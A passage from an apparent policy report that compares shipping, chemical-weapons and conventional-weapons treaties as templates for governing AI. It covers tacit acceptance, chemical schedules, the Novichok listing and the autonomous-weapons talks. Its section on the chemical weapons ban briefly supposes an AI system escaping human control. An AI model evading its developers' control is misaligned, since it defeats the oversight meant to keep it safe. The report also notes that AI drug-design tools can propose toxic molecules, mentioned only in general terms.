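A party may inspect any foreign ship in its ports that needs a MARPOL certificate. The inspector normally just checks that the certificate is valid. If the ship has no certificate, or there are clear grounds to think it does not match the one it has, the port state must keep it from sailing until it no longer poses an unreasonable threat to the sea, though the state may let it go to the nearest suitable repair yard. A ship that inspectors unduly delay is entitled to compensation.

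States outside the treaty do not issue MARPOL certificates. Article 5(4) requires parties to apply the rules to these states' ships as far as necessary to ensure they receive "no more favourable treatment". Under the IMO procedures reprinted in RISK4SEA's *Ships of Non-Parties*, inspectors should ensure that such ships undergo equivalent surveys and inspections. Lo Piccolo explains in *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause* that this protects the ships of countries that joined from being undercut by those of countries that did not.

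The clause also makes opting out of an amendment less useful. Suppose Corvia, the imaginary state that refused a lower AI threshold, declines a MARPOL amendment on fuel. Article 16 then treats Corvia as a non-party for that amendment only. When a Corvian tanker calls at a port in Bersk, which accepted the amendment, the inspector can still hold the ship to the new rule. Corvia's refusal helps only ships that stay in its own waters or trade with other states that have refused.

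Bersk is only setting conditions for entering its own ports, so this arrangement does not bind a state without its consent. It works because ships earn money by calling at foreign ports. The market-access conditions that Villalobos and Maas propose for AI would work the same way, but they would not cover a system that a company or government used only at home. MARPOL has a comparable gap, because it exempts warships and requires states only to make them comply as far as is reasonable and practicable.

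### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 the IMO's members unanimously set a goal of net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from shipping by about 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was to be the main way to reach it. The framework would add a chapter to Annex VI limiting the greenhouse gases emitted per unit of energy from a ship's fuel, counting emissions from the fuel's production through its use. It would apply to ships above 5,000 gross tonnage, which produce over 85% of shipping's emissions.

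Two emissions limits apply, and both tighten each year. A ship that exceeds the stricter limit pays for the excess, with a higher rate for any emissions above the weaker limit. According to the International Bar Association's *International Maritime Organization’s historic agreement to decarbonise shipping*, the initial prices were $100 and $380 per tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent. Ships that do better than required can sell their surplus to others. Payments for excess emissions go to a fund that rewards very clean ships and helps developing countries.

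Suppose a ship burns 10,000 tonnes of ordinary fuel in 2028, the first year of the original plan. That is about 400 million megajoules of energy, at 93.3 grams of emissions per megajoule. The weaker limit for that year was 4% below this level, and the stricter one 17% below:

| Part of the ship's emissions | Excess, grams per megajoule | Tonnes | Price per tonne | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the weaker limit | 3.7 | 1,490 | $380 | $567,000 |
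| Between the two limits | 12.1 | 4,850 | $100 | $485,000 |

The total is about $1.05 million. The fuel would cost about $8.7 million at the average price in Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026), so the framework would add roughly an eighth to the bill in its first year.

The committee approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions and the United States absent. Approving a draft requires a simple majority, but adopting the amendment requires two-thirds of the Annex VI parties voting. By the time governments met in October to decide on adoption, the US government had rejected the amendment as a "global carbon tax on Americans", as GTR's *Momentum on landmark IMO net-zero deal “fading” after talks postponed* reports.

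During that meeting, the United States, backed by Saudi Arabia and others, asked the committee to require express acceptance. It argued that such a divisive and unprecedented measure should go through the slower procedure, and accused the measure's supporters of using tacit acceptance to stifle debate. The supporters replied that they had designed the framework for tacit acceptance and that nobody had questioned this until then, and they feared that a change would make later rule-making harder.

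The choice of procedure affected the draft's timetable. *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by the shipowners' association BIMCO, points out that the draft contained fixed dates based on a 16-month wait. With express acceptance, some of those dates could have passed before the rules took effect. The chair found that most speakers favoured the usual procedure, but the committee never voted on it. Saudi Arabia's motion to adjourn for a year passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

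Those figures add up to 127 states, but Annex VI had only 108 parties. At least 19 of the states counted therefore had no vote on the amendment itself but could vote on postponing it. Adjourning also required only a simple majority. The rule that only parties to an annex can change it did not protect the framework from a procedural motion open to every IMO member.

The committee could still adopt uncontroversial changes to Annex VI. The October package had included several, among them stricter air pollution limits for ships in the North-East Atlantic. The committee adopted those limits in spring 2026, according to DNV's *IMO MEPC 84*, but sent the framework back for more talks.

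Support had meanwhile weakened. ENGINE's *Ambition won't be enough* (2026) counts 15 countries that backed the draft in April 2025 and then voted for the delay, including China, India and Panama. Liberia and Panama later called for major revisions. Together with the Marshall Islands, they register 46.5% of the world's deadweight tonnage. MARPOL counts gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's volume, so this share is only a rough guide to their power. But if all three objected, they would need allies with only a few per cent more of the world's tonnage to block an amendment that most governments had adopted.

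By November 2026 several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments do not belong in Annex VI. Article 16 requires an amendment to an annex to relate to the substance of that annex. The IMO's lawyers had already advised that the parties could decide to include payments, so the objection was partly political. But an annex on air pollution is an odd place to create an international fund, and BIMCO notes that several states had raised this concern while governments were still developing the framework.

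The committee met again from 30 November to 4 December 2026 and did not put the framework to a vote. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports that the IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, said members wanted a compromise and that forcing a decision could have made the rules harder to carry out later. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) reports that Dominguez told them it was "not agreed text". The article also cites a report that a US official had threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the measures.

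The outline is weaker than the 2025 draft. It starts with one limit, which would split into two at an unspecified date, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). Companies could also comply by investing in clean shipping projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into the fund.

Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029, with the first compliance period starting in January 2030, two years later than planned. The committee will next meet on 8 April 2027 and then from 11 October, according to The Shipping Tribune's *IMO moves towards convergence on new rules to cut ship emissions*. If it approved a finished text in April and circulated it at once, the six-month circulation period would end just before the October meeting. If the committee adopted the text at that meeting, the rules could take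 effect in February 2029 at the earliest. They could still take effect in 2029 if adopted later, but almost certainly not if they required express acceptance.

### A technical procedure for a political measure

Tacit acceptance saves time only after adoption, and the Net-Zero Framework was not adopted. The procedure may have made adoption harder. If every state had needed to ratify the framework, its opponents could have let it pass and then not ratified it. Under tacit acceptance, they had to stop it in the committee or organise enough objections afterwards. Opting out would not have helped the United States much either, because foreign ships carry most of its seaborne trade and their operators would have passed on the costs.

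High costs alone do not explain the failure. The double-hull rule made tankers more expensive to build, but the committee adopted it in March 1992 and it took effect 16 months later. The sulphur limit also passed as an amendment to Annex VI, although it raised fuel costs across the industry. Earlier measures did not always have consensus either. In 2011 the committee adopted energy-efficiency rules for new ships by 49 votes to 5, over the opposition of China and Saudi Arabia, and the rules took effect in January 2013.

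A more likely explanation is American opposition. The United States had required double hulls by national law in 1990, after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, so it had reason to want the same rule for other countries' tankers. But it used its economic power to oppose the framework. The framework also raised money for an international fund, which the earlier measures did not, and this gave governments a separate reason to object.

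The case suggests that an AI treaty could use tacit acceptance for test methods or reporting formats, and perhaps for strict limits that the leading AI states already impose at home. Tacit acceptance is much less likely to bring in a new limit that one of those states opposes. MARPOL also lets the committee choose between tacit and express acceptance each time, which invites a procedural dispute whenever a proposal is contentious. An AI treaty could avoid that dispute by specifying in advance which changes need express acceptance. Governments would then have to settle the question before they knew which of them a future limit would hurt.

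## The Chemical Weapons Convention: controls graded by schedule

The Chemical Weapons Convention grades its controls on a single hazard, whereas MARPOL has a separate annex for each kind of pollution. The Convention bans all chemical weapons and sorts particular chemicals into three lists, called schedules, with different rules on reporting, inspection and trade. States signed the treaty in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. It has 193 parties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague administers it.

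### A ban defined by purpose

Article I of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* forbids parties to develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Parties must also destroy any they already have.

Article II defines chemical weapons mainly by their intended use. Any toxic chemical, or precursor used to make one, counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and has a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. A chemical is toxic if its action on life processes can kill, permanently harm or temporarily incapacitate people or animals.

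This definition is known as the general purpose criterion. Under it, a bomb filled with chlorine is a chemical weapon, even though chlorine is on none of the schedules and water companies use it to disinfect drinking water. The condition on quantity helps when a government lies about its intentions, because a state that says it is only testing gas masks does not need 50 tonnes of nerve agent.

The schedules only identify the chemicals that governments must report and inspectors may check. The treaty expressly states that the schedules do not define chemical weapons, so using an unlisted dangerous chemical as a weapon is still illegal, although inspection is weaker.

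### The three schedules

The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* groups chemicals into schedules by how dangerous they are and how much they are used for peaceful purposes. Schedule 1 is for chemicals that states have developed as weapons, or that pose a similarly high risk, and that have little or no peaceful use. Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk, but industry does not make them in large commercial quantities. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk. Phosgene caused most of the gas deaths in the First World War, but it is in Schedule 3 because plastics manufacturers need so much of it.

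| Schedule | Example | Yearly amount above which a site must be declared | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit | Trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Any amount, except in research or medical laboratories that make under 100 g | Same as for declaration | Only between parties, for research, medicine or protection, with 30 days' notice |
| 2 | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg | Only between parties |
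| 2 | Amiton, an abandoned pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne | Only between parties |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient and mustard gas precursor | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | Only between parties |
| 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | Exports to non-parties need a certificate of peaceful use |

A country may have no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total at any time, and it must make most of them at a single small facility.

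The declaration thresholds for Schedule 2 chemicals are a tenth of the inspection thresholds, according to UK government guidance (2025). The OPCW therefore learns about a growing factory well before it can send inspectors there.

Factories that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals must also be declared. The threshold is usually 200 tonnes a year, but it falls to 30 tonnes for a chemical that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, as many nerve agents do. Inspectors may visit either kind of plant if it makes more than 200 tonnes a year. The UK government (2016) explains that these plants matter because their equipment is versatile. The rule therefore takes account of what a factory could make as well as what it makes now.

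For Schedule 3 and these other plants, the yearly limit for each country is three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, up to 20. A country with 200 such sites would receive at most 13 inspections a year. If all 200 were large enough to inspect, inspectors could visit each one about once every 15 years.

### One factory under the rules

Suppose a factory in Bersk, one of the imaginary states from earlier sections, makes thiodiglycol for ink. In 2027 it makes 800 kg, which is too little to declare. It plans to make 6 tonnes in 2028, so Bersk must declare the plan at least 60 days before that year begins and report the actual amount within 90 days after it ends. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Regime for Schedule 2 Chemicals and Facilities Related to Such Chemicals* reproduces these deadlines.

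In 2029 the factory wins a large contract and makes 12 tonnes. It is now open to inspection with as little as 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours. They compare the factory's records with its declarations, check that no thiodiglycol has gone missing, and take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals.

If production falls to 5 tonnes in 2030, the plant can still be inspected until the end of 2032, because it only needs to have exceeded the threshold in one of the previous three years. Without this rule, a company could make one large batch and be exempt from inspection the following January.

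If Corvia has not joined the treaty, the factory may not sell it even a kilogram of thiodiglycol. The factory could still sell Corvia triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in cosmetics, but Corvia would first have to certify the quantity, the final user and the use, and promise not to pass the chemical on.

Now suppose the manager secretly sells 500 kg of thiodiglycol to a group that wants to make mustard gas. That is half the amount that triggers a declaration, but the thiodiglycol is now part of a chemical weapon, and the treaty obliges Bersk to treat the sale as a crime. The thresholds only determine what a factory has to report, and the ban on chemical weapons applies to any amount.

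### How parties change the lists

Changing the treaty's articles is very hard. A majority of all parties must vote in favour at a special conference, nobody may vote against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the change. Changes to the schedules follow a simpler procedure, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV* gives in full:

| Step | What happens | Time |
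|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Any party sends a proposal to the OPCW's director-general, who passes it to the others | No fixed time |
| Evaluation | The director-general assesses the consequences | Within 60 days of receiving the proposal |
| Recommendation | The Executive Council, which has 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection | Within 90 days of receiving the proposal |
| Objection | The recommendation becomes final unless a party objects | 90 days |
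| Conference | If a party objects, the conference of all parties decides | Next session, usually once a year |
| Entry into force | The change binds every party | Normally 180 days after notification |

If no party objects, a change takes about a year. A single objection sends the proposal to the conference, which can adopt it by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails. No party can opt out of an adopted change.

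This power is stronger than that of the parties to the Montreal Protocol, who need ratification to add a chemical. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention could accept it because they had already promised not to use any toxic chemical as a weapon. Listing a chemical mostly adds reporting and inspection. A Schedule 1 listing also ends ordinary commercial use, but only chemicals with little or no such use belong there, so few companies lose much.

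The treaty also specifies that every change to the chemical lists takes this route, which avoids the kind of procedural dispute that delayed the shipping framework. Changes to other annex provisions can take it only if they are administrative or technical. The rules on challenge inspections, which let a party demand a search of any site in another party's territory, cannot be changed this way.

The parties first used the procedure in 1999, to make a minor change. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on Schedule 1, but laboratories use tiny amounts of it in diagnostic tests. The parties removed the 30-day wait for medical shipments of up to 5 milligrams.

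### Adding the Novichok agents

The schedules stayed the same for 23 years. The largest known gap was the Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) reports that Western governments knew about them by the 1990s but kept them out of the treaty negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and telling other countries what to make.

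In March 2018 someone used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Both survived. In June a couple in nearby Amesbury found a perfume bottle that contained the agent, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical.

Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, traces what followed:

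| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of agents to Schedule 1 |
| Late November 2018 | Russia proposes five groups of its own |
| 14 January 2019 | The Executive Council recommends the joint proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The Council rejects Russia's package |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the first decision and Burundi to the second |
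| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the joint proposal and four of Russia's five groups by consensus |
| 10 December 2019 | The director-general notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | The change binds all parties |

The last two dates are from the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). The whole process took 600 days. If nobody had objected, the joint proposal could have taken effect around eight months earlier, in about October 2019.

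The main obstacle was Russia's fifth group of chemicals, which the OPCW's staff found did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1. Russia dropped the group in September 2019, probably because it expected to lose a vote. It then got its other four groups listed, so both sides had a reason to join the consensus.

The proposals also differed in how broadly they described the chemicals. The joint proposal defined each family by a common core with variable parts attached. Kelle estimates that this covers at least 300 billion possible molecules, most of which nobody has ever made. Russia's versions of the same two families covered seven molecules. Russia complained that the broad definition would include chemicals not very toxic.

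The broad definition was the better choice here. A chemist can evade a list of seven molecules by slightly altering one of them. The OPCW's scientific advisers had also found no commercial use for any of the families they reviewed, so a broad definition cost industry almost nothing. The same approach would be expensive for a family that included common medicines or pesticides.

Costanzi and Koblentz note that the new listing did not require parties to declare facilities they had already dismantled. Russia had announced in April 2018 that it would demolish the institute where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. If it finished the demolition before June 2020, it had nothing to declare there.

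### Agents outside the lists

In August 2020, ten weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Germany, where he was treated, asked the OPCW for help. The OPCW's tests found a nerve agent that was not on any of the schedules. Kelle reports that the agent's structure combined features of several of the chemicals the parties had just added.

It is unclear whether anyone chose this compound because it was unlisted. An assassin needs so little that the reporting thresholds would hardly matter even for a listed chemical. Using it was still illegal under the general ban, as the use of a Novichok had been in 2018. But laboratories identify chemicals partly by comparing them with reference data, and the OPCW had long lacked such data for these agents. A gap in the lists can therefore make an attack harder to investigate.

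Kelle concluded that no list can fully put a general ban into practice, and recommended that the parties reaffirm the general purpose criterion at their 2023 review conference. That conference ended without an agreed final report.

AI could make the lists easier to evade. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who use AI to design medicines, reported that their software could propose thousands of highly toxic molecules within hours. Some were known nerve agents and others were new. The researchers did not make any of them, and the predicted toxicity of the new ones could be wrong. Producing a dangerous chemical and handling it safely also takes skills and materials that a design program does not supply. The same kind of tool can help with defence. Kelle cites a 2022 study that used machine learning to predict the properties of possible Novichok agents, so that others could prepare for ones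 not yet identified.

Adding a molecule to the schedules takes at least a year. If software can suggest new candidates faster than diplomats can list them, the treaty will depend more on its broad definitions of chemical families, its checks on precursors and versatile factories, and its ban on chemicals according to their intended purpose.

### Exceptions and violations

The ban by purpose also has a weakness, because it permits the use of chemicals for law enforcement. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic-like gas into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage crisis, and more than 120 hostages died. Russia could argue that its purpose was law enforcement, which the treaty permits without listing the chemicals police may use. Many drugs of this kind, which act on the central nervous system, are ordinary medicines, so strict limits on them would hurt hospitals.

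In 2021 the conference decided by vote that spraying such chemicals as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement. The decision interpreted the treaty without changing its text or schedules, so a state that voted against it can dispute whether it is bound, as some parties to the Basel Convention did over hazardous waste.

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and declared a stockpile for destruction. OPCW investigators later found that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in three attacks in March 2017. Sarin is on Schedule 1 and chlorine is on no schedule, but the treaty prohibited all three attacks, so the violations had little to do with definitions.

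In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the facilities behind these attacks, according to HSToday. Syria did not comply, and in 2021 the conference suspended the country's voting rights. Russia, Syria's ally, could veto stronger measures in the UN Security Council.

The situation finally changed when President Assad's government fell in December 2024. The new authorities have cooperated with inspectors. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that in August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared bombs, which had gone undetected through more than a decade of declarations and inspections. The remaining work needs money, and Koblentz (2026) warns in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States has halted its funding for finding and destroying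 chemical weapons.

A challenge inspection is the treaty's strongest tool against a party that hides weapons, but no party requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments may fear that an inspection would find nothing, or that the accused state would demand an inspection in return.

### What carries over to AI

An AI treaty could, like the Convention, combine a general ban with graded lists. Parties would promise never to build or use AI to cause mass harm, for example, and an annex would list the systems they had to report or open to inspection. A new kind of dangerous system would then fall under the ban before anyone had listed it. Updating the annex would also be less contentious than moving a system between the four risk tiers proposed for AI, because a change of tier can by itself take a product off the market.

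The separate levels for declaration and inspection would also be useful, since governments could see a developer approaching the stricter level. The rule on versatile factories would help too, because a data centre able to train a dangerous model could be declared even if its owner did not plan to train one.

The purpose test would work less well for AI. It suits chemical weapons because someone has to decide to poison people. It would cover a person who used AI to attack a power grid, but it might not cover a developer whose system escaped human control, since that developer may have had only peaceful intentions. To address loss of control, a treaty would need a ban based on the risk a system poses rather than on its developer's intent. States would then have to agree on how to measure that risk, which the chemical ban does not require.

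Chemicals are also easier to classify than AI models because a given molecule does not change. Sarin has the same structure and effects everywhere, and any competent laboratory can identify it. Developers can retrain an AI model, remove its safeguards or connect it to new tools, so a model that inspectors assessed as safe may be dangerous a few months later.

Schedule 1 includes broad families of chemicals, which suggests a partial solution. An annex could treat every model derived from a listed one as listed too, unless the developer shows that the derived model is safe. Inspectors would still have to prove where a model came from, and a developer could hide this by training a new model on the listed model's answers.

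Thresholds based on quantity are also hard to apply to AI models. A kilogram of BZ is less dangerous than a tonne, so it makes sense to ignore small amounts. But people can copy a model freely, so no number of copies is small enough to ignore. The thresholds would therefore have to apply to something developers cannot copy, such as chips or the computing power used in training.

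## The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and a protocol on autonomous weapons

States adopted the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in October 1980. Its 11 articles cover scope, membership and how to make further rules, but they do not ban any weapons. Each of its protocols covers one kind of weapon. The convention's full title describes these weapons as ones that may be "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects". A weapon is excessively injurious if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, and indiscriminate if its users cannot aim it at soldiers without also hitting civilians.

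The convention has 128 parties, including the United States, Russia, China and India. They have been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest protocols on nine subjects, including military AI, and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI does not cover national defence. The talks under the 1980 convention are therefore the closest governments have come to adding an AI protocol to an existing framework.

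### How the convention works

| Protocol | Weapon | Adopted | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect | 1980 | Do not use weapons that injure mainly in this way |
| II | Landmines and booby traps | 1980, stricter version 1996 | Do not aim them at civilians; record and later clear minefields |
| III | Incendiary weapons | 1980 | Do not drop them from aircraft on targets among civilians |
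| IV | Blinding lasers | 1995 | Do not use or transfer them |
| V | Explosive remnants of war | 2003 | Clear unexploded shells and bombs after the fighting |

To join the convention, a state must accept at least two protocols of its choice. This means every member accepts some limits, but the minimum is low. Protocol I, for example, bans a kind of weapon that hardly any army wants, one that leaves glass or plastic in the body. The United States joined in 1995 with Protocols I and II, and accepted the other three only in 2009. It also made a reservation that lets it use incendiary weapons near civilians if it judges that other weapons would do more harm.

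A new protocol takes effect six months after 20 states accept it, whatever the size of their armies. It then binds only the states that have accepted it, and by default only in relation to each other. Suppose that Ardia and Bersk, two of the imaginary states from earlier sections, accept a protocol on autonomous weapons and Corvia refuses. If Ardia and Corvia go to war, the protocol does not restrain Ardia unless Corvia agrees to apply it too, although the general laws of war still bind both. A state with a dangerous neighbour therefore risks less by joining, but the protocol would restrain its members least in wars against states that rejected it.

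The convention has regular meetings and a small support staff, but no inspectors.

### Blinding lasers

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s and 1970s to measure distances and guide bombs. By the 1980s several were also studying lasers that could burn an enemy's retina from far away, an injury that doctors cannot repair. Sweden and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, began pressing for a ban in 1986. The ICRC then brought together eye specialists, psychologists and military experts to study how such weapons would work and what they would do to people.

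In 1995 blinding laser weapons were close to wide use. A Chinese state company was advertising a portable model at arms fairs, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. The US government had opposed a ban but changed its policy that September. It cancelled the Army's laser the next month, and on 13 October the convention's first review conference adopted Protocol IV.

The protocol covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to the naked eye, so armies could keep their rangefinders and guidance lasers even though these can blind people by accident. It prohibits using or transferring blinding laser weapons, but not developing or stockpiling them.

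The ban on blinding lasers succeeded partly because generals had other ways to stop enemy soldiers and did not want their own troops blinded. No army has since made these lasers an ordinary weapon. The case shows that governments can agree to give up a weapon before they depend on it. For autonomous weapons, much of that opportunity has passed, because Russia and Ukraine already use drones that can complete an attack after losing contact with the operator.

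### Consensus and the treaties made elsewhere

Under article 8, states must adopt a new protocol "in the same manner" as the convention, which they adopted by consensus. The parties also use consensus for almost everything else, including the mandates of their expert groups. A single government can therefore block a protocol that it would never have to join. It may want to because even a protocol it doesn't join can make a weapon disreputable, discourage allies from hosting or buying it, and supply evidence for a customary rule that binds all states.

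Landmines were the convention's first serious test. In the early 1990s they were killing or injuring thousands of civilians a year, often long after a war had ended. The parties spent more than two years revising Protocol II and adopted the revised version in May 1996. It banned the use of anti-personnel mines that metal detectors could not find. It also required armies either to fence and watch their minefields or to use mines of which at least 90% would destroy themselves within 30 days. States could postpone some of these requirements for up to nine years.

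Many governments thought this was far too weak. In October 1996 Canada invited them to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban, to be negotiated outside the convention. The final negotiations, held in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for mines in Korea, and left the talks when the others refused. In December 1997, as planned, 122 states signed the ban.

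Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, followed a similar course. In November 2006 the convention's parties could not agree to negotiate a ban, so Norway started separate talks. These produced a treaty in May 2008, which states signed in Oslo that December. The convention's parties kept working on their own protocol, and their 2011 draft would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. The United States, Russia and China could have accepted something like it. About 50 other states refused because they thought it would give legal cover to newer munitions that the Oslo treaty banned. In this case the consensus rule let the governments that wanted a stronger ban block a weak text.

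| | Landmines | Cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|
| Result under the convention | Restrictions on use | No protocol |
| Separate treaty | Ottawa, 1997 | Oslo, 2008 |
| What it bans | Use, production, storage and transfer of all anti-personnel mines | The same, for nearly all cluster munitions |
| Time to destroy stocks | 4 years | 8 years |
| Parties | About 160 | About 110 |
| Major states outside | United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel | United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Brazil |

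The Ottawa treaty has more parties than the revised Protocol II, which has just over 100. But the protocol binds all six major states that stayed out of the Ottawa treaty, and those states own most of the world's remaining mines.

The separate treaties still had large effects. Parties to the Ottawa treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stored mines, and by the end of 2023 every party to the Oslo treaty that had declared cluster munitions had destroyed them. Both treaties also influenced countries that had not joined, for a time. The United States almost stopped using either weapon, but it sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024. Russia's war in Ukraine has also led some members to leave. Lithuania left the Oslo treaty in March 2025 and then the Ottawa treaty, which Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland also left. All five border Russia, which never accepted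 either ban.

### From discussion to a list of elements

The parties agreed in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, they held informal meetings of experts in 2014, 2015 and 2016, then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. Every party can take part, and the members are diplomats and officials who speak for their governments, so "experts" is slightly misleading. In 2019 the group agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions on using these weapons.

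A review conference in December 2021 ended without an agreement to go further. Al Arabiya's *UN talks adjourn without deal to regulate killer robots* (2021) reports that Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a treaty, and that the United States had earlier pointed to possible benefits of such weapons, including precision. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026.

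That year the parties gave the group a more specific task, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, presented a draft in 2024 and kept revising it over 30 days of formal meetings in three years. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that support for using this draft in treaty negotiations grew from 42 states in September 2025 to over 70 a year later.

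The convention's other business was going badly. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the parties' 2025 annual meeting lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate. On 4 September 2026, the last day of the experts' talks, three diplomats told Le Poidevin of Reuters that American and Russian opposition put the outcome in doubt. The group stopped the clock, met again that evening and adopted its report by consensus.

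### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The report's definition covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Diplomats had tried for years to agree on a definition.

According to the United Nations transcript of the session, the chair read out the group's understanding of the text before the group adopted it. Under that understanding, the definition depends on what a system can do. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's intended purpose or main function. An air-defence gun designed to shoot down missiles would therefore count if it could also pick out and attack a crewed aircraft without an operator's intervention. Protocol IV, by contrast, covers only lasers designed to blind. The broader test prevents a manufacturer from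 escaping the rules by describing a weapon differently. But it also covers weapons that armies already have and value, which makes strict rules harder to accept.

The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have chosen and a category of targets from which the system chooses. Suppose an Ardian officer sees six enemy tanks near a bridge and sends drones to destroy those six. On the chair's reading, the officer has chosen a specific group of targets, and the drones would probably fall outside the definition. If the officer instead tells the drones to destroy any tank they find within 10 kilometres, the drones identify the tanks and select which to hit, so they are an autonomous weapon. The same drones could be used either way, so an observer could not tell from the hardware whether the rules applied.

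It is also uncertain which parts the definition covers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as of December, referred to a "functionally integrated combination" of parts. The final text only requires parts "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that this may be much wider. A missile battery can fire without data from a military weather station, so the old wording excluded the station. In a modern network, however, one sensor may find a target, a second may confirm it and a program may pass it to whichever weapon is nearest, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. Under the new wording, any of these parts might be covered just because it could contribute to an attack.

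The chair maintained that both versions mean the same thing. If EJIL: Talk! is right, states that must review the legality of new weapons might also have to review sensors and software that are not weapons. A company's program for analysing satellite images could become part of an autonomous weapon if an army connected it to one.

### What the elements would prohibit and require

The elements follow a two-tier approach, prohibiting some systems and regulating the rest. One prohibition in the July draft covered autonomous weapons if their users could not anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the laws of war require. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes this prohibition as a way to put the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. France said after the September session that the final report keeps clear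 prohibitions, but these appear to add little to what the law already forbids.

For other autonomous weapons, the draft required human judgement and control and listed measures for exercising them. It also required testing in realistic and varied conditions. The functions that find and attack targets had to be predictable and reliable, and people had to be able to trace and explain how the system worked. When presenting the final report, the chair described a slightly different requirement, that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The report also covers responsibility and accountability.

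People can exercise human control without approving each shot. Italy noted that they can do so "directly or indirectly", which suggests that decisions made before an attack can count. Turkey stated for the record that it does not read the text as requiring constant direct control, or as preventing a system from acting by itself within limits a person has already authorised. In the tank example, the officer might meet this standard by choosing the area and the type of target, provided the officer had good reason to know how the drones would behave there. The central disagreement is whether that is enough human control, and the elements do not resolve it.

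The ICRC wanted two further rules. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine would struggle to recognise when a soldier is wounded or surrendering. The second, which earlier drafts had included, would restrict these weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus that carries soldiers in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, but a tank remains a military target. Without these rules, a state could follow the elements and still use an autonomous drone to target enemy soldiers.

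The group weakened the text further in its final days. The transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records the chair's reasons for deleting one paragraph. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria said the paragraph had dealt with manufacturing, among other things.

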